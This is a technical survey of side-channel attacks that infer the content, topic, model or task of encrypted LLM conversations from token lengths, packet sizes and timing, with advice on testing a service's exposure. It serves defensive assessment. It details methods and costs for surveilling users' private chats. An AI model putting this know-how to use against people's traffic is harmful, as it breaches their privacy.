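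*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) measured between 3.6 and 4.2 characters per token in English poems and stories, depending on the tokeniser. Lengths that average four characters can supply at most 3.2 bits per token (the entropy of a geometric distribution with that mean), which gives a rough ceiling on $H(T)$. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, or 2.4 to 5.2 bits for a four-character token. The ceiling is therefore about as large as the uncertainty in the text itself, so reconstruction isn't hopeless, although the lengths supply less in practice because they are partly predictable from one another.

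An observer can have a good chance of guessing the text even when many bits of uncertainty remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of the 795,600 sentences has a probability of one half and the rest share the other half equally. About 10.8 bits of uncertainty remain, yet the observer's first guess is right half the time. Knowing what a service tends to write can therefore matter more than the number of texts that fit the token lengths.

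Grammar narrows the possible wording, since "about your" must eventually lead to a noun. Context narrows it further, since a sentence on how to apply an itch cream may well come before one on how often to use it. The model's habits also help. Weiss and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to open recipes with "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for" and to answer personal questions with a disclaimer about having no personal beliefs. Layout is another clue. A colon with two line breaks, the numeral 1 and a full stop give the lengths 3, 1, 1, so the start of a numbered list is easy to spot.

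### Translating lengths into sentences

Weiss and colleagues treated reconstruction as translation from token lengths into English. They started from Google's T5 model and added a symbol to its vocabulary for each token length. Models already associate numbers with the lengths of words, but tokens include spaces, punctuation and parts of words, so the researchers had to train T5 on the new symbols.

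They first divided each reply into pieces of roughly a sentence, which they call segments. A token of length 1 is nearly always a punctuation mark, because even the token for "a" usually includes the space before it. The program therefore cuts the sequence at every 1 and joins any piece of fewer than ten tokens to the next. The resulting segments only approximate sentences. For example, the first sentence of the rash reply has only eight tokens, and the second is "Where is it, and what does it look like?" Applied literally, the rule would put the first cut after "Where is it," in the middle of the second sentence.

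One model reconstructs the first segment from its token lengths alone. A second model reconstructs each later segment from its token lengths and the text of the segment before it. In training, that earlier text is correct, but in an attack it is only a guess, so an early mistake can cause errors in every later segment. Each model generates several candidates for a segment, and the program keeps the one with the highest probability under that model.

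The training text came from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations generated with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers used the first reply from each of 570,000 general conversations. These replies averaged about 12.6 segments of 17.5 tokens each. The researchers kept 10,000 replies for testing and dropped test prompts that closely resembled a training prompt. Training took about two days for the first model and ten for the second.

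The main score is the *cosine similarity* between the original and the reconstruction. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score measures how closely the two lists align, from −1 to 1. To set a threshold for success, the researchers showed 100 people 50 pairs of sentences and asked whether the reconstruction revealed the original's content or topic in any way. Most said yes when the similarity was above about 0.5, so the researchers used that as the threshold for inferring the topic. They used 0.9 as the threshold for an accurate reconstruction.

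| Part of the reply | Topic inferred (above 0.5) | Accurately reconstructed (above 0.9) | Identical to the last character |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 52.8% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| First two segments | 44.8% | 20.0% | 6.5% |
| First five segments | 38.5% | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 8.8% | 1.1% |

The first row contains the paper's two best-known figures, 27% reconstructed and 53% of topics inferred. Both are shares of first segments, although the abstract describes them as shares of an assistant's responses and later work such as *Detecting Shadow AI* repeats that wording. For whole replies, the accurate share is about one in eleven. The March 2024 preprint by Weiss and colleagues gave slightly higher figures, 29% and 55%, which still circulate because Cloudflare and others quoted them at the time.

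Openings are easiest to reconstruct because assistants begin in a small number of ways and often repeat the question. The model perfectly reconstructed the opening "The most common signs and symptoms of depression in young adults include", which reveals most of what the user asked. Later segments are harder because they contain more specific information and fewer stock phrases, and because their reconstruction depends on the opening. When the first segment scored above 0.6, the whole reply generally passed the threshold for success.

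### What happened outside the ideal case

These results depend on the observer having good examples of the target's writing. When Weiss and colleagues trained the same kind of model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies, its success rate on first segments fell from 53% to 5%. Prompting existing models without special training gave 0.07%. The 0.07% figure is a poor guide to current models because it dates from early 2024 and the prompt described the numbers as word lengths rather than token lengths.

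The subject matter also affected the results. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to invent prompts on topics that UltraChat did not cover, and the success rate on the replies was 28%.

The researchers then captured real traffic from four services. When the services did not merge tokens, the success rate on first segments was 38% for ChatGPT's web page, 53% for OpenAI's marketplace of custom chatbots and 41% for Microsoft's Copilot. During the day, when tokens sometimes arrived together, the rates fell to 36%, 50% and 30%. OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs at all hours. Its success rate was 18%, and only 5% of first segments were reconstructed accurately. In each case the researchers had retrained the model on examples with the same kind of merging.

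The Copilot result came from a model trained only on OpenAI's replies, and the paper presents it as evidence that the attack transfers between assistants. But the paper also lists Copilot as a GPT-4 service, so the result is only weak evidence that the attack transfers between models from different companies.

Before adding padding, Cloudflare ran the researchers' test program and reproduced their examples, but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other replies and other models. Cloudflare published no figures, so its finding is a reason for caution about the headline rates but doesn't provide better ones.

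Cloudflare also pointed out that the observer has no original text to compare a guess with. In one of Weiss and colleagues' examples, the original reply said that alcohol can have a harmful effect on "liver function", and the model produced "sleep patterns". If each word is one token, both phrases have the lengths 6 and 9. The reconstructed sentence reads well and fits the traffic perfectly, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the lengths. The reconstruction counted as a success because its similarity to the original was 0.66.

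The model's confidence helps somewhat in choosing between attempts, but a confident guess can still be wrong. An observer who accurately reconstructs 27% of openings therefore doesn't know which reconstructions are accurate.

### NetEcho

The 2024 method needs a separate model for each way of grouping tokens. Zhang and colleagues designed NetEcho, published in October 2025, to work across services that group tokens differently. It measures how many tokens arrive together and how many characters are in each token, or in each group when a packet contains several. Some servers have the model propose several tokens at once and keep those that pass a check, so the tokens come out in bursts whose sizes depend partly on the text.

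How much an observer can learn depends on how the service groups its tokens. The GPT-4o API consistently sent tokens in pairs, so the token counts were almost useless and only the combined length of each pair helped. If a service pads its messages well enough to hide the lengths, the observer can use only the bursts.

NetEcho assumes that conversations with similar content produce similar traffic. The researchers used an ordinary customer account to send 5,000 to 10,000 prompts of the kind they expected from a victim, and stored each conversation with its traffic. They then trained two networks together, one for traffic and one for text, to produce similar outputs for the same conversation. When new traffic arrives, a classifier predicts its topic and the system retrieves the stored conversations that match it best.

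A language model on the researchers' own computer then writes a reply, using the retrieved conversations as examples. At each step it can choose only tokens of the observed length. If the service groups tokens, only each group's total length has to match. For a group of two tokens with 11 characters in total, "Hello" and " world" fits, as does any other pair of that total length.

The user's prompt is harder to recover than the reply because it travels in one message and exposes no token lengths. NetEcho gives a reasoning model the reconstructed reply and the retrieved prompts, ordered by how closely their traffic matches the victim's, and has it write several possible prompts. NetEcho then sends these to the real service, checks which one produces traffic closest to the victim's, and adds the results to its collection. This process runs for up to three rounds.

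This gives the observer a partial check on a guess, which the 2024 method lacked. The observer can rule out prompts whose replies produce very different traffic but can't confirm the right one, because two prompts may lead to similar traffic and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

### What NetEcho recovered

Zhang and colleagues tested six set-ups, trying to recover 100 medical and 100 legal conversations with each. The medical prompts listed a patient's symptoms and asked which disease from a given list fitted best, and the legal prompts concerned contract clauses. The table shows how similar the recovered replies were to the originals, character by character, with 1 meaning identical.

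| Set-up | Lengths exposed | Medical replies | Legal replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat page | Every token | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek's API | Groups of one to three | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o API | Mostly pairs | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| The researchers' chat page built on GPT | Every token | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| The researchers' chat page, open Qwen3 model | Every token | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| The researchers' API, open Qwen3 model | Groups | 0.33 | 0.72 |
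| Retrieved example alone, no reconstruction | | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The last row, the most useful comparison, shows the score for returning a stored conversation that resembles the victim's. Exposing every token length raised the legal scores far above this baseline. Grouping tokens reduced the gain, and very little of it remained on the GPT-4o API, where the reconstructed legal replies had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the originals, slightly below the 0.84 for the retrieved examples. DeepSeek's long medical replies were also hard to recover accurately, while GPT-4o's replies, about a third as long, were easier.

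NetEcho's main result is an average success rate of 95%. However, the paper counted a conversation as recovered when the average similarity of its prompt and reply reached 50%, which is a low bar for such uniform material. On the mean of the researchers' three similarity measures (characters, words and meaning), the retrieved examples alone averaged 0.69 on the medical data and 0.52 on the legal data, so another patient's conversation would typically have passed. Reconstruction raised these averages to about 0.75 and 0.68, a real gain but much smaller than the success rate suggests.

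Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test with 80,000 samples spread unevenly across 100 legal topics. By the same standard, the method recovered 98% of conversations from the chat page and 88% from the API. Results were worse for the conversations that differed most from the stored examples, with average similarities of around 50%.

The NetEcho researchers call two of their set-ups padded, but in the chat page the padding covered only the connection to the model, and they measured the unpadded connection to the user. They did not attack the padded chat pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When they simulated padding that hid the lengths, topic recognition fell to the level that the bursts alone could support.

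The assumption that similar content produces similar traffic may not hold well outside narrow applications. *SkillWatermark* describes a small test with an AI agent and two astronomy questions, one about planets and one about black holes. Traffic for the two questions formed separate clusters when the wording was fixed, but the clusters overlapped completely when a language model rephrased the questions in different conversational styles. This doesn't refute NetEcho, because the test used the traffic of whole agent sessions rather than token lengths, and the paper promotes a rival method. But NetEcho's evidence comes from two kinds of highly standardised text, and Pouryousef and colleagues note that similar attacks on web browsing have often lost accuracy in realistic conditions.

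### What this means for a service in 2026

The riskiest service is a specialised one that sends each token separately and gives short, formulaic answers. A legal or medical assistant built on a vendor's API can easily fit this description. An observer of such a service could plausibly recover much of the wording of a reply at modest cost. Zhang and colleagues used about $55 of API calls and 150 hours of graphics-card time to attack 1,200 conversations, and an attacker can reuse the stored examples.

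Grouping tokens makes an open-ended assistant's replies harder to recover, but it does not make them safe. The 18% rate for OpenAI's paired tokens in 2024 and the weak legal results on GPT-4o in 2025 both suggest this. Neither paper shows that an observer can recover text from a service that pads every message on the connection to the user.

The model trained in 2024 would probably do badly against a current assistant, because it learned GPT-4's phrases. The method would still work with new training examples, and the tools have improved. T5 was already old in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues used only local models that fit on two graphics cards. The published rates are therefore better read as the results of a small team than as an upper limit on what token lengths reveal.

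Better models cannot remove the ambiguity between texts with the same token lengths. "A dose of 40 mg" and "a dose of 80 mg" will almost always have the same lengths, so an observer can only judge which is more likely in context. Names, quantities and test results are often the most sensitive details in a reply and the least predictable. Both papers tested English, so their rates do not carry over to languages with different token lengths.

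### Deciding what counts as a successful reconstruction

Similarity scores don't measure whether private information leaked. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) used a different standard in *Detokenization Leaks*, which studies another side channel, the memory activity of a computer running a model locally. They asked a language model to judge whether the reconstruction had the same meaning as the original. The table compares examples scored under the two standards.

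| Original | Reconstruction | Similarity | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal considerations for couples considering divorce | Legal considerations for someone considering divorce | 0.92 | Threshold | Success |
| Harmful effect of alcohol on liver function | Harmful effect of alcohol on sleep patterns | 0.66 | Threshold | Success |
| Foods that help mental focus | Foods that help weight loss | 0.53 | Threshold | Success |
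| Health benefits of drinking beer in moderation | Health benefits of athletes' eating disorders | 0.53 | Model as judge | Failure |
| Symptoms shared by fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome | Symptoms shared by cyanobacteria and fungi | 0.45 | Model as judge | Success |

The judge correctly rejected the beer example, which the threshold would have accepted, but the judge also accepted a reconstruction that replaced two illnesses with bacteria and fungi. Neither standard is reliable for a single reply, so an assessor who uses either one should have a person check a sample of the verdicts.

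A better test lists the facts a customer would want to keep private, such as the diagnosis, the party to a contract or the sum in dispute, and counts how often the reconstruction gets each one right. It should count recovery of the general subject separately. Revealing the subject can be harmful on its own, as in the divorce example, but an observer may not need token lengths to infer it.

Each count needs a baseline from the same system without the victim's token lengths. The assessor can supply the lengths of an unrelated reply from the same service, or score a typical reply. If a medical assistant gives the same three diagnoses most of the time, an observer will often guess the right one without seeing any traffic. Only improvement over this baseline is evidence that token lengths leak the text.

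The test prompts should include topics and phrasings absent from the attacker's examples, because the drop from 53% to 28% in 2024 shows how much an overlap can inflate the result. First segments and whole replies need separate scores, and so do replies of different lengths.

Finally, the assessor should rank the reconstructions by the system's own confidence and report the accuracy of the most confident ones. Zhang and colleagues found that their model gave noticeably lower probabilities to replies it had built from the wrong topic, so an observer can discard some of the failures. A method that is right 10% of the time could still do serious damage if the observer could tell which 10% were right. Without that information, even a method that is right half the time would mostly give the observer a topic and some plausible but unreliable details.

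## Testing whether traffic reveals the topic, task or model

A reconstruction can get most of the words wrong and still reveal the subject. The reconstruction that replaced "liver function" with "sleep patterns" still showed that someone had asked what alcohol does to the body. An observer who wants only the subject can skip reconstruction and train a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into groups chosen in advance.

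Identifying a reply's topic takes far less information than recovering its text. Picking one of ten equally likely topics takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. By Shannon's estimate, a reply of 200 four-character tokens contains roughly 500 to 1,000 bits, so the observer needs less than 1% of that. The evidence can come from the whole reply, since each token length that is slightly more common in one topic than in another adds a little. Ambiguity is also less of a problem. "A dose of 40 mg" and "a dose of 80 mg" look the same in the traffic, but both belong under medicine.

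Zhang and colleagues measured topic recognition on the services they used for NetEcho. They trained a small neural network to choose among ten diseases or ten kinds of contract clause, which took about ten minutes on one graphics card. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table shows how often the network was right when it saw only how many tokens arrived together, and when it could also use the lengths of tokens or groups.

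| Set-up | Bursts only (medical / legal) | With lengths (medical / legal) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat page | 73% / 55% | 98% / 93% |
| DeepSeek's API | 73% / 54% | 94% / 89% |
| GPT-4o API | 11% / 10% | 73% / 81% |
| The researchers' chat page built on GPT | 11% / 11% | 92% / 89% |

On the GPT-4o API, reconstructing the text added almost nothing beyond what a retrieved legal example provided, but the classifier identified the right kind of clause 81% of the time. Grouping tokens in pairs therefore protects the wording much better than the topic.

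### Whisper Leak

Sorting conversations into ten known topics is an easy test because every conversation belongs to one of them. Someone monitoring a network for one sensitive subject has to find it among conversations about everything else. McDonald and Bar Or designed Whisper Leak for this harder task.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic. A language model wrote 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and the researchers sent each version 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site, once each. They shuffled the order and inserted extra spaces at random so that providers couldn't reuse stored results. For each reply, they recorded the size of every encrypted record and the time between records. They did this for 28 models at 11 providers.

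The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier. LightGBM builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence in order. The third adapts DistilBERT, a small language model, by sorting sizes and times into 50 bins each and treating every bin as a token. In each of five trials, they kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing and trained on the rest.

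*Recall* is the share of target conversations that a classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are targets. Flagging only the most suspicious conversations usually raises precision but lowers recall. McDonald and Bar Or's main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. Random flagging would score about 50% in their test.

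The table gives the best score that any of the three classifiers reached on six of the models.

| Model | Estimated tokens per event | Sizes only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
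| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

Twelve of the 28 models scored above 98% and 17 above 97%. The paper's text puts 17 above 98%, but its table doesn't support that. For the most exposed models, sizes accounted for nearly all of the score. For Claude 3 Haiku, sizes and timing were equally informative and worked much better together, so hiding only one would leave a usable signal. Grouping tokens did not reliably protect a model, since Qwen2.5 Plus sent more than four tokens per event and still scored 99%.

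The scores would probably rise with more training data. When McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, all three classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. Raising the temperature setting, which makes the model's replies more random, had no statistically significant effect.

The experiment was also easier than real surveillance because most of the 100 versions ask whether money laundering is illegal, and a model will tend to answer them in similar ways. The classifier may have learned to recognise the answer to that one question rather than the topic. A customer who asks how to report a suspicious client raises the same subject but would get a different kind of reply. The background probably also contained few conversations about related subjects, such as tax evasion or fraud, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

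### How rare targets affect precision

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 background conversations for every target conversation. Precision was still 100% for 17 models at 20% recall, and for eight models at 50% recall. Microsoft summarised this as surveillance with no false alarms, but cautioned that the figures are projections limited by the volume and variety of the test data.

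Let $r$ be the recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate (the share of background conversations that the classifier wrongly flags) and $N$ the number of background conversations per target. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + fN}$$

Suppose a network carries a million conversations and 100 of them, one in 10,000, concern the target topic. At 20% recall, the observer catches 20. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 adds about 100 unrelated conversations, so precision is 20/120, or 17%. A rate of 1 in 1,000,000 adds about one, so precision is 20/21, or 95%.

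A tester can claim a very low false-alarm rate only after checking many background conversations. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ conversations is $(1-f)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/f$. The last column of the table uses this rule.

| False-alarm rate | Precision at 20% recall, one target in 10,000 | Background conversations, with no false alarm, needed to rule out a higher rate |
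|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 3,000,000 |

Whisper Leak's projected figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm in that set would become 4.3 false alarms per target on the imagined network, so precision at 50% recall would be 0.5/4.8, or 10.5%, which is exactly the figure for four of the models. A precision of 100% therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 conversations. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 780, which would give a precision of 1.5% at 20% recall. Claude 3 Haiku's projected precision at that recall is 1.2%, which corresponds to about four false alarms in the test set, compared with none for a model at 100%.

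Whisper Leak is strong evidence that traffic reveals a conversation's topic, but weak evidence that an internet provider could find the one conversation in 10,000 on a target topic without too many false alarms. Precision also depends on who is watching, because the topic is more common on some networks than others. If one conversation in 100 concerns the target, as might happen in a bank's compliance department, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 95% precision.

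McDonald and Bar Or point out that an observer could also combine several conversations by the same person. With 20% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the classifier would flag both of two target conversations 4% of the time and both of two innocent ones once in 100 million, if its errors are independent. They probably aren't, because an accountant who often asks about tax law could trigger the same false alarm every week.

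Researchers met this problem earlier in *website fingerprinting*, which means using encrypted traffic to identify the sites people visit. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) describes it as the base-rate fallacy and cites earlier work showing that imprecise attacks generally fail once people can visit any site. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) tested attacks on real users' traffic on Tor, a network that hides who visits which site. With ten background page loads per target, the best attack had 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, so with 10,000 background loads per target the same attack would have a precision of about 2%.

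### Identifying the model, the kind of prompt and the task

Besides the topic, an observer might want to know which model wrote a reply, what kind of prompt it answered, and what a team of AI agents was working on. (An agent is a program that lets a model plan steps and use tools.) In September 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues published a benchmark for these three questions. The main part has 60,000 exchanges, made by sending each of 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times. The six prompt categories are summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests. The agent part has 2,838 runs, according to the abstract, in ten task categories such as bug fixing, contract analysis and bargaining.

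The classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. For single exchanges, it used 168 statistics about packet sizes, directions and times. The results in the abstract are higher than those in the paper's detailed experiments.

| What the classifier inferred | Blind guessing | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models replied | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
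| Which of six categories the prompt belonged to | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Which of ten tasks a team of agents was doing | 10% | 90.7% | 85.3% or 86.0%, depending on how the agents were organised |

Statistics about bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction, were the most useful for recognising the model. On their own they identified it 94% of the time, compared with only 30% for statistics about total volume. Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated, without a classifier, how much information leaks. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes 3.32 bits, and the number of bytes per reply burst provided 3.02 of them.

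Some of that signal may have little to do with how a model writes. The smallest reply burst hardly varied within any one model but took eight different values across the ten. Pouryousef and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the serving software streams, ends or labels a reply. Including the model's name in a message would have the same effect, because longer names make longer messages. The classifier made few errors in separating two models built on the same base model, Qwen3-14B. It therefore identifies a particular installation, and the same model on another server might look different.

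Request size also helped to reveal a prompt's category. The median request ranged from 77.5 bytes in one category to 1,388 in another, presumably because prompts in the longer category included a text to summarise. A classifier that saw only the requests was right 52% of the time. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore based their main result on reply traffic alone and tested each classifier on prompts it had never seen. The 67.4% is an average over the ten models. Code and mathematics were the hardest categories to tell apart.

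### How far the benchmark generalises

The 60,000 exchanges contain only 60 different prompts, ten per category. Sending a prompt 100 times shows how much a model's replies vary, but not the range of things people ask. How well the code generation result applies to real traffic depends on whether ten requests such as "Implement binary search in Python" resemble what programmers usually ask.

The ten models were of modest size and ran on the researchers' own server, so there was no commercial provider padding or grouping the tokens and no heavy traffic from other customers to disturb the timing. The classifier also had to name one of the ten models even if none of them wrote the reply, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would mistake an unfamiliar model for a known one. Adding more known models lowered accuracy only somewhat, from 98.5% with five to 92.2% with twenty.

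Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt without changing the task, and model identification fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature to 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5 lowered it to 75.0%, 88.8% and 80.0%, respectively. The researchers present these changes as possible defences, but the results also show that the classifier was sensitive to conditions missing from its training data. An observer could recover some of the loss by training on varied prompts and settings.

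The agent results have a similar weakness. A classifier was 83% accurate when trained and tested on the same arrangement of agents. Accuracy fell to 52% when it was trained on agents that reported to a central planner and tested on agents that talked to one another directly, or the reverse. Accuracy fell less when the classifier saw only one agent's connection to the model. It still identified the task 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on the arrangement.

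Identifying the model is perhaps the least worrying of the three for many services, because a network observer can usually see which company's servers a customer connects to, and that company may offer only a few models. It matters more when one address serves many models, as with a gateway, or when a business wants to conceal which model its product uses.

### Traffic from agents

Agents expose more than chat does because they also wait for searches, run code, and send images and files, and each activity changes the traffic. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind NetEcho, tested a system called AgentPrint on this traffic. They chose 50 popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users publish in OpenAI's store, and wrote 150 prompts for each. An automated browser ran the conversations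 and captured 7,311 usable traces.

AgentPrint divides each trace into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. A neural network of a type common in image recognition then uses these counts to identify which of the 50 GPTs was in use. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.866. Without the traffic to other websites, such as pages the browser loaded after a click on a link, the score was 0.824.

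AgentPrint doesn't need token lengths. Its traffic captures came from ChatGPT's web page, which NetEcho's survey had classified as fully defended. Padding each message by a few bytes can't hide a pause of several seconds followed by a large image.

The set-up favoured the observer, however. The researchers left out GPTs that used no tools, wrote prompts to trigger each GPT's special functions, and discarded short text-only replies, although GPTs that mostly produced text were the hardest to tell apart. When they added 428 traces from 166 unlisted GPTs, the F1 score fell only slightly, to 0.848. But the data then contained 17 traces from listed GPTs for every one from an unlisted GPT. By the paper's figures, the top 50 had about 48 million visits out of more than 172 million conversations with all GPTs in 2024, so unlisted GPTs probably accounted for most real use.

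Zhang, Deng and colleagues also guessed people's occupations from the GPTs they used. The system's top three guesses, out of about a dozen broad groups, included the right one for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real people. The real people picked GPTs from a list in a survey, and the researchers simulated the errors that traffic analysis would add. Always guessing managers, technologists, and clerks and service workers would have been right for 33 of the 49 (67%). The system's top guess was right for 46%, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager". These results are a reason to treat GPT use as sensitive, but they don't show that an observer can profile a population.

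Agents that run on a user's own computer expose another kind of traffic. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that research a question by visiting 70 to 140 web domains. Their method recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts from only the addresses and times of those visits, according to a similarity measure they designed. A provider's padding can't hide these visits because they never pass through the provider's servers.

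### Designing a test for one's own service

A test needs to specify an observer and a secret. For a debt-advice assistant, the observer might be a landlord who runs the building's Wi-Fi, and the secret might be that a tenant uses the assistant. For a general chatbot, the observer might be an internet provider looking for questions about abortion. The choice of observer and secret determines how rare the targets are, so the assessor should calculate precision for several plausible base rates.

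The target questions should come from different people and cover different things a customer might ask about the subject. The assessor should hold out whole types of question for testing, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising paraphrases of its training questions. The background should include many questions on closely related subjects, such as miscarriage and contraception when the target subject is abortion.

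Real traffic makes the best background. Shadbeh and colleagues recorded Tor traffic without users' addresses or destinations and combined it with target page loads they generated. An operator can do the same with the sizes and times of real replies, without storing any text. The background will then include a few unlabeled target conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is a target, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten. A classifier with 20% recall would flag about two of them, which the assessor would wrongly count as false alarms. The data also needs protection, since *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that inferring topics from traffic comes uncomfortably close to reading the content.

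The assessor should also record traffic on the connection that reaches the user, over several ordinary networks with other activity on the line. The classifier should be trained on some networks and tested on others. When Shadbeh and colleagues did this, precision fell from 98.0% to 95.6% and recall from 96.8% to 92.2%. Classifiers that ignored timing were less affected by the change.

Testing requests, replies, sizes and timing separately helps to find shortcuts like those in the benchmark. If requests alone reveal the topic, the assessor should check whether customers' prompts differ in length by topic or only the test prompts do. When testing model identification, it is worth first ruling out a fixed label in each message as the explanation.

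A weak result from one classifier doesn't show that the traffic is safe, because another classifier may do much better. For Llama 4 Scout, served by Groq, Whisper Leak's LSTM scored at most 70% and its DistilBERT classifier 97.6%. An earlier Tor study found much weaker attacks, but Shadbeh and colleagues argue that its training method handicapped the attacker. The study trained its classifier on traffic from a different point in the network and labeled whole sites rather than pages. The assessor should also plot accuracy against the amount of training data. If accuracy is still rising with the largest training set, an observer who collects more data would do better than the test.

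Suppose a classifier flags 400 of 2,000 target conversations and 5 of 100,000 background ones. Its recall is 20% and its measured false-alarm rate is 1 in 20,000. Precision is then 29% if one conversation in 10,000 is a target, and 98% if one in 100 is. Five false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be about 1 in 9,500, which would lower the 29% to 16%. Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate lets a buyer recalculate precision for an observer whose traffic contains a different share of targets.

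The assessor should repeat the test whenever the model, its tokeniser or the streaming format changes. If the old classifier does badly after an update, the assessor should retrain it on new traffic before drawing any conclusion, because an observer would retrain theirs too.

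## Testing what reply length and generation speed reveal

Even if a service hides the length of every token, an observer can estimate roughly how many tokens a reply contains, because longer replies take longer to generate. Microsoft suggests turning off streaming, but this doesn't remove the signal, because the observer still knows the reply's total size and how long the user waited for it.

These totals reveal little about an open-ended conversation. When Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify which of six kinds of prompt a reply answered, a classifier using only the reply's volume was right 37% of the time, compared with 55% for one using only packet timing and 17% for guessing. Adding volume to the other measurements made almost no difference. Totals reveal more when a service does one narrow job, such as translation, and the length of the reply depends on something private.

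### From a reply time to a token count

A model processes the whole prompt mostly in parallel, then writes the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. It stores its intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so every step takes about the same amount of work. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as linear in the number of output steps. This is only approximate, because each step gets slightly slower as the text grows.

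Let $T$ be the time from the request to the end of the reply, $t_1$ the delay before the first token and $d$ the time for each further token. Then a reply of $n$ tokens takes

$$T \approx t_1 + (n-1)\,d, \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx 1 + \frac{T - t_1}{d}$$

Suppose an observer times a reply at 6.5 seconds. In the observer's own test requests to the same service that afternoon, the first token took half a second and each later token took 30 milliseconds. The observer would estimate the reply's length as 1 + 6.0/0.030, or 201 tokens.

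The estimate is only as accurate as $d$. In Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark, the typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds across the ten models. An observer who didn't know which model was running could therefore estimate anywhere from about 116 to 317 tokens for the same reply. If the model reasons before it answers, the time also includes generating the hidden reasoning tokens.

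In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) measured the correlation between reply time and token count. It was between 0.987 and 1 for open models running on their own machine, but only 0.37 for GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet. At 0.37, a linear fit to token count would explain about 14% of the variation in reply times. Network delays varied by roughly 30%, while the time per token on OpenAI's servers varied more than twofold, even without the extreme outliers. To correct for this, they sent their own request every minute during the attack and took the median of the last five measurements of $t_1$ and $d$.

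### Identifying the language of a translation

Languages need different numbers of tokens for the same content, and Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used this to work out which language someone was translating into. Their observer knows the source language and sees only the sizes and times of the encrypted messages. The method uses two ratios, output bytes per token and output bytes per input byte, neither of which depends much on the length of the user's text.

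Suppose a server takes 30 milliseconds per token and returns a translation of 240 bytes. If generation took 1.8 seconds, the text has about 60 tokens averaging four bytes each, which would fit a language the tokeniser handles well. If it took 3.6 seconds, the text has about 120 tokens averaging two bytes each, so the tokeniser must be splitting it into small pieces.

The researchers tested Tower, a multilingual variant of Llama 2, and two dedicated translation models, M2M100 and MBart50. They recorded 1,000 translations into each language and tried to identify the target language from 50 requests by the same user. With exact token counts, the average precision was 82.5% for Tower, 77.3% for M2M100 and 80.6% for MBart50. Random guessing among the 9 to 12 languages would be right about one time in ten. The researchers then put the user's computer in Ohio and the server in Oregon and used only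 reply times. Average precision hardly changed (83.2%, 75.8% and 81.3%).

The averages hide large differences between languages. In the timing test, Chinese and Russian scored 100% on all three models, while Spanish scored between 52% and 68% because the method confused it with closely related languages.

The set-up also favoured the observer. The server handled one request at a time, which a busy commercial service would not do. Precision on Tower fell to 48% with a single translation instead of 50, and was 66% with ten.

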